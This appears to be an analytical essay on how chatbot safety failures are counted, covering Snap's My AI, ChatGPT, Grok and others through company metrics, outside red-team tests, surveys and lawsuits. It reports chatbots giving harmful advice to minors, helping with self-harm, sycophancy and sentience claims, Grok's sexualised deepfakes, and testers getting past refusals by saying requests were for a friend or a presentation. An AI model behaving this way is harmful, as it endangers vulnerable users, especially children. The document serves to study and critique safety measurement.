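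In a separate comparison of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. If voice made up 5 per cent of a service's conversations and contained emotional cues ten times as often as text, it would supply about a third of the conversations with such cues. A company would miss that third if it reviewed only text, and would hide most of the difference if it reported a single rate for text and voice.

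### One count for swear words and self-harm

A single rate like Snap's counts a repeated swear word the same as instructions for self-harm, so two products can have equal rates and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each fails 100 times in a million responses, but in different ways. A simple measure of expected harm multiplies the number of failures of each kind by a weight for its seriousness and adds the results. If a repeated swear word has a weight of 1, the comparison looks like this:

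| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated swear words | 99 | 60 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 1 | 40 |
| All failures | 100 | 100 |
| Harm, if instructions have a weight of 10 | 109 | 460 |
| Harm, if instructions have a weight of 1,000 | 1,099 | 40,060 |

Nobody knows the right weight, and people would reasonably disagree about it, but Product B is worse for any weight above 1. Readers need a breakdown by category to apply their own weights and check whether this conclusion still holds, because from the total alone they would have to call the products equally safe.

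A product can also become more harmful while its failure rate falls. If Product A's developers cut the number of swear words from 99 to 49, but a new model raises the number of self-harm instructions from 1 to 20, total failures drop from 100 to 69. The company could announce a reduction of about 30 per cent, even though total harm would be about 18 times as high if each self-harm instruction counted as much as 1,000 swear words.

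OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how easily this could happen with real categories. Per 100,000 responses, the model produced disallowed sexual content 110 times and unsafe help with self-harm or suicide 3.7 times. If the self-harm rate tripled, a fall of about 7 per cent in the sexual content rate would keep their combined rate unchanged.

OpenAI's nine categories outside disallowed content have a similar range. One covers the model asking for needless confirmation instead of getting on with a task. This is irritating but seldom dangerous, and it happened 17.6 times per 100,000 responses. In a combined total, it would add almost five times as many cases as unsafe help with self-harm.

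Even a single category can include both trivial and serious cases. OpenAI's harassment category covers abusive, hostile and threatening content, so it could include both an insult in a joke and a credible threat. The same response may also harm one person more than another. A casual remark about skipping meals might have little effect on most users but harm someone with an eating disorder. A company would have to judge severity from the conversation, using something like the four-level scale that Sharma and colleagues applied to Claude.

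### Dividing by the number of risky situations

A smoke alarm with a dead battery is correctly silent on every day without a fire. If a house has a fire once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, the alarm is wrong on 0.01 per cent of days. But its usefulness depends on how often it goes off when there is a fire, which that figure doesn't measure.

For many of the worst failures of chatbots, the equivalent is the conditional failure rate, and OpenAI has published figures from which an outsider could apparently calculate it for ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated what share of messages showed signs of each kind of risk, and in 2026 Williams and colleagues reported how often GPT-5.4 failed in categories with similar names. Dividing the later figures by the earlier ones gives:

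| Subject | Failures per 100,000 responses, March 2026 | Risky messages per 100,000, October 2025 | Failures ÷ risky messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 3.7 | 50 | 7 per cent |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 10 | 52 per cent |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 30 | 107 per cent |

The last result is impossible. In the 700,000 conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled, it would mean about 225 bad responses to about 210 risky messages. A chatbot can't mishandle more risky messages than it receives, so the two sets of figures must measure different things.

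The definitions differ most clearly for emotional reliance. The 2025 figure counts messages in which the user seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. The 2026 figure counts responses in which the model encouraged harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. If a user asks for a dinner recipe and the chatbot adds that nobody else understands them as well as it does, the exchange counts towards the 2026 figure but not the 2025 one.

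The other two subjects have subtler mismatches. The 2025 figure for mental health covers possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania, whereas OpenAI describes isolated delusions as a less severe signal. A response that reinforces an isolated delusion could therefore count as a failure in 2026 even if the 2025 figure would not have counted the user's message. The 2025 figure for messages covers suicidal thoughts and intent, while the 2026 category also includes unsafe help with self-harm by someone who has no wish to die.

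The 2025 and 2026 figures also cover different traffic. The 2026 rates come from the Thinking version of GPT-5.4 and leave out several kinds of conversation, such as Temporary Chats. OpenAI did not list any exclusions for its 2025 estimates. Five months also passed between the two measurements.

These problems affect all three rows, so the 7 and 52 per cent are no more reliable than the 107, although they look possible. The same division using the 12.6 emotional-reliance failures per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 gives 42 per cent, which someone might have mistaken for a real finding.

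OpenAI could measure how often risky messages get bad responses by running both the detector for risky messages and the grader for bad responses on the same conversations. If the 2025 shares still held, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 350 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. That would be enough to estimate a failure rate of around 7 per cent to within about 3 percentage points, before allowing for the grader's mistakes. The sample would contain only about 70 messages with signs of psychosis or mania, so an estimated failure rate near 50 per cent would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction.

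For failures that can occur without a risky situation, all responses are a sensible denominator and the conditional rate is the wrong measure. The remark about nobody else understanding the user, for example, came in response to a request for a recipe. A company that examined only messages with signs of attachment would never find it.

### What to compare the counts with

These calculations can be taken too far. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 0.01 per cent of responses, someone who uses it for recipes and homework will probably get through 1,000 responses without a failure, even if failures are independent. At a rate of 1 per cent, at least one failure would be almost certain over the same number of responses, so the difference matters a great deal to ordinary users. Phang and colleagues found that most people in their samples used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways.

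The concentration table likewise gives only the worst possible case. A group with 1 per cent of responses could have a failure rate of 1 per cent, but its actual rate could also be 0.01 per cent or zero. Critics who want to show that a chatbot fails a particular group need evidence about that group.

A large count is evidence that a chatbot is doing harm only if it exceeds the number expected without the chatbot. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms and emotional distress are "universally present in human societies", and a service with 800 million weekly users is bound to include many people who are ill. Suppose 0.05 per cent of similar people who did not use ChatGPT would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Then 400,000 of the 560,000 users would be expected to show signs anyway, leaving an excess of 160,000. If the share among non-users were also 0.07 per cent, there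 would be no excess. The share among non-users would be difficult to measure, because OpenAI's detector looks for signs in text and most people who do not use a chatbot leave no such text to search.

Even an excess would not prove that the chatbot caused the distress. In a trial by Phang and colleagues, longer use and initial loneliness were both associated with worse well-being. Lonely people may use chatbots more often, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both.

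A fair way to judge a chatbot's bad responses is to compare them with what would have happened without it. Suppose 100,000 suicidal people consult a chatbot that responds badly to 2 per cent of them, or 2,000 people. If they would otherwise have asked on a web forum where 10 per cent got a harmful response, the chatbot has prevented 8,000 failures. If they would have called a crisis line that handled 1 per cent of calls badly, it has added 1,000. A reader who doesn't know which alternative is more realistic can't tell whether 2,000 failures is a good or a bad result.

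OpenAI's point about distress helps explain why so many users are at risk, but it has little bearing on the conditional failure rate. The managers of a crisis line are responsible for how their staff respond to callers, even though the line did not cause the callers' despair.

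## Tests and counts made by outsiders

Outsiders can't read a company's logs, but they can open an account, pretend to be someone at risk and see what the chatbot writes. They can also send it a prepared list of prompts and count the harmful responses. Either way, they measure how often the chatbot fails in situations they chose, without learning how often real users get into those situations.

### My AI before Snap's figure

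The first outside testers of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, reported failures within about two weeks of its launch. On 10 March 2023 Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, posted the results of a test by his colleague Aza Raskin, who had signed up as a 13-year-old girl. Four days later Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, published *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI* (Fowler, 2023). He tested the chatbot while posing as a 15-year-old and also verified part of Raskin's test.

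Posing as a girl, Raskin told My AI about a new friend who was 18 years older, and later about a trip with him during which she would turn 13. This was the conversation about lying to her parents that Nextgov wrongly credited to the Post's reporter. When Raskin brought up sex, My AI advised waiting until she was ready but also suggested ways to make it special. Bennet (2023), a US senator, wrote to Snap and four other companies about these tests. He noted that in one test My AI had told a supposed child how to cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers.

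Fowler's conversations went wrong more gradually. My AI wouldn't recommend a brand of beer for a 15th birthday party and reminded him of the drinking age. Later in the same chat, it told him how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis. It was more careful in short conversations, while in long ones its answers seemed to stop taking his age into account. A reviewer who saw only the advice about smells might have passed it without knowing the user's age.

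Snap's spokeswoman told Fowler that the company had programmed My AI to minimise harm, that the product was experimental, and that users should not rely on it for advice. Three weeks later Snap published its rate of 0.01 per cent for a period that probably included both tests.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the testers' results without knowing how many responses they read. But suppose they read 1,000 in total, and each response had a 0.01 per cent chance of failing. The expected number of failures would be 0.1, and the chance of five or more would be less than one in ten million. The testers reported at least five. So My AI probably failed far more often in conversations like these than it did on average, or Snap's definition of a failure excluded responses that most parents would call failures, or both.

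Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, reviewed the chatbot again after Snap gave parents a way to limit their teenagers' access. In *My AI*, the reviewers welcome that change but report that they could still "easily recreate" results similar to the earlier failures on accounts that modelled underage users. They also found that the harmful or misleading responses were unlikely to trigger My AI's safeguards. If Snap measured its failure rate with software similar to those safeguards, it would have missed the same responses.

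The word "easily" doesn't give a rate, and an outsider's result can go out of date within days. Users posted responses in which My AI had spelled out a racial slur. When reporters at Vice tried similar requests the following week, they got an error message. Snap did not say whether it had changed the chatbot. When a second tester can't reproduce a failure, the first result may have been a fluke, or the company may have fixed the fault.

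### Sixty prompts and 1,200 responses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a much larger test of ChatGPT. Researchers opened three accounts as 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm and suicide, one in extreme dieting, and one in drink and drugs. They sent ChatGPT 20 prepared prompts from each account. When it refused, they tried saying the question was for a friend or a presentation, and this often got a harmful response.

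The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that software developers use. They labelled the 1,200 responses by hand and counted a response as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 responses (53 per cent) harmful. The share was 66 per cent for eating disorders, 50 per cent for drink and drugs, and 44 per cent for suicide and self-harm.

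The 53 per cent figure is the share of responses that were harmful, though the campaign group's summary wrongly gives it as "53% of prompts". Through the API, 36 of the 60 prompts (60 per cent) produced at least one harmful response. In the app, 45 did (75 per cent).

All 638 harmful responses came from 36 of the 60 prompts. ChatGPT gave harmful responses to those 36 prompts 89 per cent of the time (638 of 720) and never to the other 24. Sending each prompt 20 times showed fairly well how ChatGPT handled that prompt, but added little information about other prompts. The margin of error for the overall rate of harmful responses would be about 3 percentage points if the 1,200 responses were independent, but at least 11 if the 60 prompts were a random sample of dangerous questions.

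The researchers based the prompts on earlier research and on what they knew of vulnerable teenagers' behaviour, including posts on self-harm forums, rather than sampling at random. The prompts ranged from factual questions that a health leaflet might answer to direct requests for dangerous help. If the researchers had left out the 24 prompts that never produced a harmful response, they would have reported a harmful-response rate of 89 per cent. If they had instead added 60 harmless prompts, the rate would have been about 27 per cent. Rates from OpenAI's own test sets of difficult prompts also depend on which prompts are included.

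The 53 per cent figure and a live failure rate of 0.01 per cent could both be true if no more than about one in 5,300 of ChatGPT's responses were to requests like these. The campaign group could not measure that share.

#### The app and the API

An API test can make a product look safer than it is. ChatGPT did worse in the app than through the API, even though the researchers sent each prompt through the API 20 times. They suggest that hidden settings or instructions in the app may make the model more compliant. In the app, they could also keep asking after a refusal, and the earlier conversation may have made ChatGPT more willing to help.

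Testing through the API can also do the opposite, because it leaves out any filters, crisis banners or age rules that a company has added to the app. The accounts in this test had a registered age of 13, whereas the API requests had no age attached.

The researchers had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's 2026 replay study excluded API traffic and conversations from users who had turned that setting off, so tests run with it off would not have affected the study's failure rates.

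Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of the test conversations, according to the agency's report on PBS, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The evidence for the failures therefore does not come from the campaign group alone. OpenAI replied that it was working on ChatGPT's ability to identify emotional distress, but it did not directly address the findings, according to MarketBeat's *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*.

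### The same prompts, newer models

The campaign group ran a second test in 2025, comparing GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Futurism reports that GPT-5 produced harmful content in 63 of 120 responses (53 per cent) and GPT-4o in 52 of 120 (43 per cent). The group's chief executive said the "upgrade" generates more potential harm.

A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six if the models were equally safe and the responses independent. The group's two results for GPT-4o differed by at least as much, since a version of that model had produced harmful responses 53 per cent of the time in the first test. The test is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, though it gives no sign that GPT-5 was much better.

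OpenAI replied that the results did not reflect its latest improvements, including an updated GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates that update to 3 October. This is a fair answer about the chatbot people were using by then, but it doesn't contradict the results for the earlier version. Companies can often give this answer because they replace their models faster than outsiders can test them.

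The remedy is to run the prompts again. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 of them to six general-purpose models, as well as to Ash, which gave harmful responses 6.2 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses from the other six:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Drink and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 54.0 |
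| GPT-5.2 | 29.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 8.2 | 40.1 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 35.1 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 12.7 | 38.1 | 24.5 |

Gemini was the safest model on suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 on eating disorders, and DeepSeek on drink and drugs. Both of GPT-5's successors did worse than GPT-5 on all three subjects. Telling the model that the request was for a presentation raised DeepSeek's rate on eating disorders from 35 to 80 per cent, but lowered GPT-5.2's rate on suicide and self-harm from 29 to 23 per cent.

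GPT-5's rates here are far below the 53 per cent that the campaign group reported for it. Stamatis and colleagues used only some of the prompts, graded the responses with a language model, and may have tested a different version of GPT-5. Any of these could explain the difference. They point out that their comparison covers models reached through an API and so doesn't show how safe the finished products are.

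#### One prompt and one grader

A single prompt can account for nearly all of a published rate. Stamatis and colleagues also repeated an earlier study's 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5.1 directly answered the six riskiest questions 13.7 per cent of the time. The rate for one of the six was 81 per cent, and without that question the average would have been about 0.2 per cent.

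The choice of grader can affect the count just as much. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge responses against rules that two trainee clinical psychologists had settled. Its judgments called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, in 55 of the 65 responses that already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. An outsider who relied on the first set of judgments would wrongly report that 85 per cent of the 65 responses lacked a crisis resource.

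### After the user says no

A test can also stop too early. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when a suicidal user turns down a referral, meaning any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026.

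Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians had written. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five thoughts of suicide, and five some intent to act. If the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user kept declining until the chatbot stopped recommending it or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history. The researchers used each statement ten times with each chatbot.

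In 99.7 per cent of conversations, the chatbot's first response recommended outside help, so a one-message test would have given all 17 chatbots nearly perfect scores. They differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, so it almost always stopped at the first. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of a possible ten. Nearly every conversation in this study would have passed the Ash audit, which required only that the user receive crisis resources.

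Stopping early is not clearly a failure, and Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every response after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its responses once the subject had changed. A company could choose the measure that made its own chatbot look better. Nepal and colleagues also found that all the chatbots shared the weakness of rarely asking what was stopping the user from seeking help. Of the 8,818 responses that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2 per cent) asked this.

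The chatbots persisted through an average of only 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed intent to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But the odds that they would return to the referral after the change of subject were about ten times as high when the user had expressed intent. In all five cases where the researchers tested two successive versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner.

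#### How they checked the labels

During each conversation, one language model labelled whether a response contained a referral, which determined whether the script continued. A second model, Grok 4.3, labelled the responses again afterwards. Their referral labels matched 98.6 per cent of the time, so the results on persistence probably don't depend much on which model did the labelling.

The labels for other behaviour, such as asking about safety, are less certain. One member of the team labelled 100 responses without seeing Grok's labels, and agreed with Grok on 90.9 per cent of 991 judgments. The researchers kept only the items with a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, above 0.60. Because they used only one human rater, they could not measure how often people would disagree. xAI, which makes Grok, also had a chatbot in the test.

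Nepal and colleagues used the API without any standing instructions, so the finished apps may behave differently. Their simulated user also declined in the same words every time, while a real person might explain, hesitate or give in. The study shows how the chatbots react to a user who keeps declining, but it doesn't measure how many users do so.

### Counting Grok's public images

Outsiders can estimate how often a chatbot breaks rules in live use when its output is public. xAI's chatbot Grok posts images on the social network X at users' request, and X launched a new feature for this on 29 December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images Grok had publicly posted by 8 January, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million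 sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model classified the sampled images.

The model judged 12,995 of the sampled images sexualised, or 65 per cent. Applying that share to all the images gave an estimate of 3,002,712, the figure reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 30,000 either way, so the exact figure is too precise. "About 3 million" is well supported if the model's judgements were accurate.

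The estimate for children is less precise and more sensitive to false alarms. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If the classifier had wrongly put one in 1,000 of the other images in this category, that would have added about 20 to the sample's count, unless people removed them.

The New York Times (2026) made a separate count using 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated conservatively that at least 41 per cent of the posts contained sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million over nine days. This is lower than the campaign group's 65 per cent, but that group also counted men and children and covered slightly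 different dates. Both counts support the conclusion that a very large share of Grok's public images were sexualised.

This rate covers what users asked for and received, so it is far better evidence about live use than a list of prompts. It applies only to those eleven days. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It is impossible to tell from an image alone whether the person in it is real or agreed to it, so a count of sexualised images may include some that are not deepfakes made without consent.

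Because the posts were public, outsiders could also check whether X removed them. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children were still accessible on 15 January.

No outsider could make such a count for My AI or ChatGPT, because conversations with them are private unless users volunteer them to a collection such as WildChat. Researchers depend on the platform for access even to public posts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images.

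### What one bad response establishes

A single bad response proves that the chatbot can produce it, and that the safeguards in place that day did not stop it. If a company has claimed that its product never responds that way, one genuine example disproves the claim. Some failures, such as My AI's advice to the supposed 13-year-old, are also serious enough that a single case is reason to act.

How much a published bad response shows about frequency depends on how many attempts the tester made. Suppose a tester asks a question once and gets a bad response. That would be unlikely if the chance of a bad response were below 5 per cent, so the true chance is probably higher. But if the tester asked 100 times and published only the one bad response, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Testers should therefore publish every attempt, including those that produced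 acceptable responses.

These minimums apply only to the question the tester asked. To estimate how many users have had a similar conversation, someone has to search the company's logs. An outsider's example also helps with that search, because it shows the company a kind of failure it may never have thought to count.

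## Surveys, shared conversations and court records

Surveys, chat logs that users hand over, and lawsuits start from people who describe what a chatbot did to them, whether or not its maker would call it a violation. These sources can reveal harms from responses that a company's graders would pass. Because they don't start from a sample of responses, they can't provide a failure rate, but it is easy to misuse their findings as one.

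### What teenagers told pollsters

Common Sense Media, the non-profit that tested My AI, commissioned a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The questions were about "AI companions", described as digital friends or characters to text or talk with, such as Character.AI and Replika. ChatGPT and Claude also counted if a teenager used them as companions. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Robb and Mann report that 72 per cent had used a companion at least once. Of these 758 users, 34 per cent answered yes to the question "Have you ever felt uncomfortable with something an AI companion has said or done?": 19 per cent had felt this once or twice, 9 per cent occasionally and 6 per cent frequently.

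Snap's 0.01 per cent and the survey's 34 per cent measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that Snap was wrong. Snap's figure is a share of one chatbot's responses over about five weeks. The survey's is a share of users, and covers any companion they have tried, for as long as they can remember. If each response had a 0.01 per cent chance of upsetting its reader, about 34 per cent of users would have been upset at least once after 4,200 responses each.

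Many of these teenagers had probably received far fewer than that, since more than a quarter of the users used a companion less than a few times a month. So whatever made them uncomfortable was probably more common than one response in 10,000. But it may not have broken any rule. A teenager might feel uncomfortable because a chatbot correctly suggested a crisis line, or because it sounded too human. The survey probably also missed responses that broke a rule without making the teenager uncomfortable. My AI's advice on a trip with a man 18 years older might have pleased a real 13-year-old, who would then have answered no. Robb and Mann also warn that teenagers may not recognise inappropriate content as a problem and may be reluctant to report it.

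The sample is fairly good but imperfect. About two-thirds of the teenagers came from a panel that pollsters had recruited at random, with a cumulative response rate of 10.3 per cent, and the rest came from a panel of volunteers. The pollsters weighted the answers to match the population. Robb and Mann suspect that some respondents counted ordinary homework help as companionship, despite the definition.

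#### A different question in 2026

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) describes the successor survey, which covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. The 823 who had used chatbots were asked whether one had ever said or shown them something they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". This time 17 per cent said yes, and 8 per cent said it had happened more than once. Another 6 per cent preferred not to answer.

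The fall from 34 to 17 per cent doesn't show that chatbots became safer. The second survey included younger children, asked about all chatbots instead of only companion chatbots, and asked about something more serious than discomfort. A single survey that put one question to half its respondents and the other question to the rest would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

Only 33 per cent of the children who had seen something inappropriate told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, while 53 per cent did not and the rest declined to say. A company that relies on parents' complaints will therefore miss most of what these children noticed, as well as anything inappropriate that they did not notice.

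### Meta's survey and Meta's metric

Meta measured bullying on Instagram both through a user survey and as a share of views. In 2021 it surveyed about 238,000 Instagram users on bad experiences in the previous seven days. According to the complaint that 33 US states filed against Meta in October 2023, 28.3 per cent of respondents had witnessed bullying on Instagram that week, and 8.1 per cent had been its target. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta publicly reported that 0.05 to 0.06 per cent of views on Instagram were of content containing bullying or harassment.

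The states alleged that the low public figure misled people about how often users met such content. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called it absurd to suggest that the surveys and the prevalence metrics conflicted, because they measured different things. He has a point about the arithmetic, since at a prevalence of 0.055 per cent, someone who saw 600 posts and comments in a week would have about a 28 per cent chance of seeing at least one that Meta would count as bullying.

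But Meta published only its prevalence figures, not the survey results that a parent would have wanted. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later advised Instagram, brought the survey to public attention in 2023. Among users under 16, 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Meta's prevalence figures miss some of these advances, because people can make them in private messages, which the figures leave out, and in words that no content rule forbids.

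A chatbot company could run a survey like Meta's and avoid much of the confusion by asking a random sample of users about the past seven days and publishing the answers beside the share of users who received at least one non-conforming response that week. Because both figures would count users over the same period, most of the remaining gap would come from differences between the users' judgement and the company's rules, faulty memory, and missed violations.

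### Logs from people who became deluded

Chat logs record the months of conversation that a teenager sums up in one word when answering a survey. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people whom AI has harmed emotionally. GPT-4o was the model in 81 per cent of the messages for which the model was known.

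About half the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message after reading samples of the logs, then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label every message. It saw each one with the three before it. The main results were:

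- 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking;
- 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient;
- 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance;
- over 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way (the paper also gives this as over 80 per cent).

Snap's 2023 list of forbidden subjects covers almost none of this.

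#### How far to trust the labels

The percentages are probably too high on average. To check the grader, the researchers labelled 280 randomly chosen messages themselves, each for one of the 28 definitions. A majority of the three readers judged that 25 messages fitted. The grader had marked 49, including 19 of those 25. That is about twice as many as the researchers marked, but the error varied from one definition to another, so halving each percentage would not reliably correct it.

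Two researchers read every message the grader had marked as one of the two most serious kinds. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and 82 of 133 as expressing thoughts of violence against others. These counts leave out any messages the grader missed, and the researchers had chosen a strict threshold.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within its next few messages in 56.4 per cent of cases. In 9.9 per cent, it encouraged or helped with self-harm. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3 per cent and 17 per cent. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it is the rounded value of the 16.7 per cent of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

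#### A low rate among severe cases

The 69 suicidal messages are 0.018 per cent of all the messages, or about 0.035 per cent of the users' messages if users wrote half of them. OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT as a whole was 0.05 per cent. The comparison is loose because OpenAI also counted implicit signs, but the rate was no higher in this group, even though it was chosen for severe harm.

Failures can also look rare when counted per message. If the chatbots encouraged or helped with self-harm in response to 9.9 per cent of the 69 disclosures, that is about seven cases among some 196,000 chatbot messages, or 0.004 per cent. This count would miss any such help the chatbots gave at other points. Still, a company that checked these 19 people's logs for this one failure could have reported a rate below Snap's 0.01 per cent, even though one of the users had died by suicide.

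Long conversations explain much of this. The longest had 5,067 messages, and the harmless or merely strange messages in such a log lower the proportion that are dangerous. Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is only a correlation, since people who fall in love with a chatbot may simply have more to say to it. But it suggests that a reviewer who samples only short conversations would see few of these exchanges.

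#### What the selection rules out

These logs show what severe cases look like but not how common they are. The researchers found the 19 users through a support organisation, press coverage and word of mouth, and included only logs that showed delusions. Three of the users wrote or received 57 per cent of the messages, so the percentages mostly describe those three people's conversations.

The study also had no comparison group. Some of these behaviours, such as praise and friendly summaries of what the user just wrote, are presumably common in harmless conversations too. Moore and colleagues therefore warn against using their definitions to tell delusional conversations from others, and they do not claim to have shown what caused the delusions.

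Estimating frequency requires a random sample, such as the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied. The two kinds of study are most useful together, because a company can use the logs to decide which behavior to describe in its grader's instructions and the random sample to estimate how often that behavior occurs.

### One teenager's flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Raine and Raine, in their *First Amended Complaint*, give unusually detailed counts of what they allege OpenAI's own systems recorded:

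| Alleged count | Messages |
|---|---|
| Flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
| Flagged with over 50 per cent confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with over 90 per cent confidence | 23 |

These figures are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. They are counts of messages about self-harm, not of bad responses. They also depend on the threshold, and the first row has 16 times as many messages as the last.

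The parents allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, when Adam was having more than 300 "chats" a day. If each chat was a single message, the system flagged roughly 1 per cent of his messages even near the end. On a service that handles billions of messages a day, all 377 flags would be too few to noticeably change any published rate. A measure of the share of users with flagged messages would count Adam once, the same as someone with a single flag. Neither figure would show the weekly increase, which was probably the clearest warning. To detect it, a company has to link each person's flags over time.

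A company can also detect a risk without acting on it. According to the parents, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Adam's conversations, although ChatGPT would refuse requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that the detector gave a self-harm score of 0 per cent to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations. So a company could have a sensitive detector and still fail its users, and the detector's average performance can hide a miss that outweighs its successes.

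#### OpenAI's answer

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its November 2025 court response, denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors years before he used it. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

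Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and give dangerous help at other times in the same months. Many of these conversations might have passed the Ash audit, which checked only for missing crisis resources. Neither count can establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the death, because that depends on one person's history.

#### Rules and tests that changed

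The parents also allege in their complaint that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its category of "disallowed content" and instead instructed the model to take extra care in risky situations. If that is right, a failure rate measured against the written policy could have fallen even if ChatGPT's responses stayed the same.

The parents cite two scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100 per cent when each test was a single prompt, and 73.5 per cent when the tests had several turns. The second set may also have contained harder requests, so the extra turns may not explain the whole drop. But Adam's conversations were long, and OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post, which the parents quote, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

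### Legal actions over My AI

Snap never published the sample size or method behind its 0.01 per cent figure. Lawsuits and investigations could in principle reveal both, but so far they have produced allegations about My AI and no figure for how often its responses break the rules.

On 16 January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the complaint concerns Snap's chatbot, My AI, and "the allegedly resulting risks and harms" to young users. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. According to EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025), the FTC said it had found "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law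 or about to, but gave no details.

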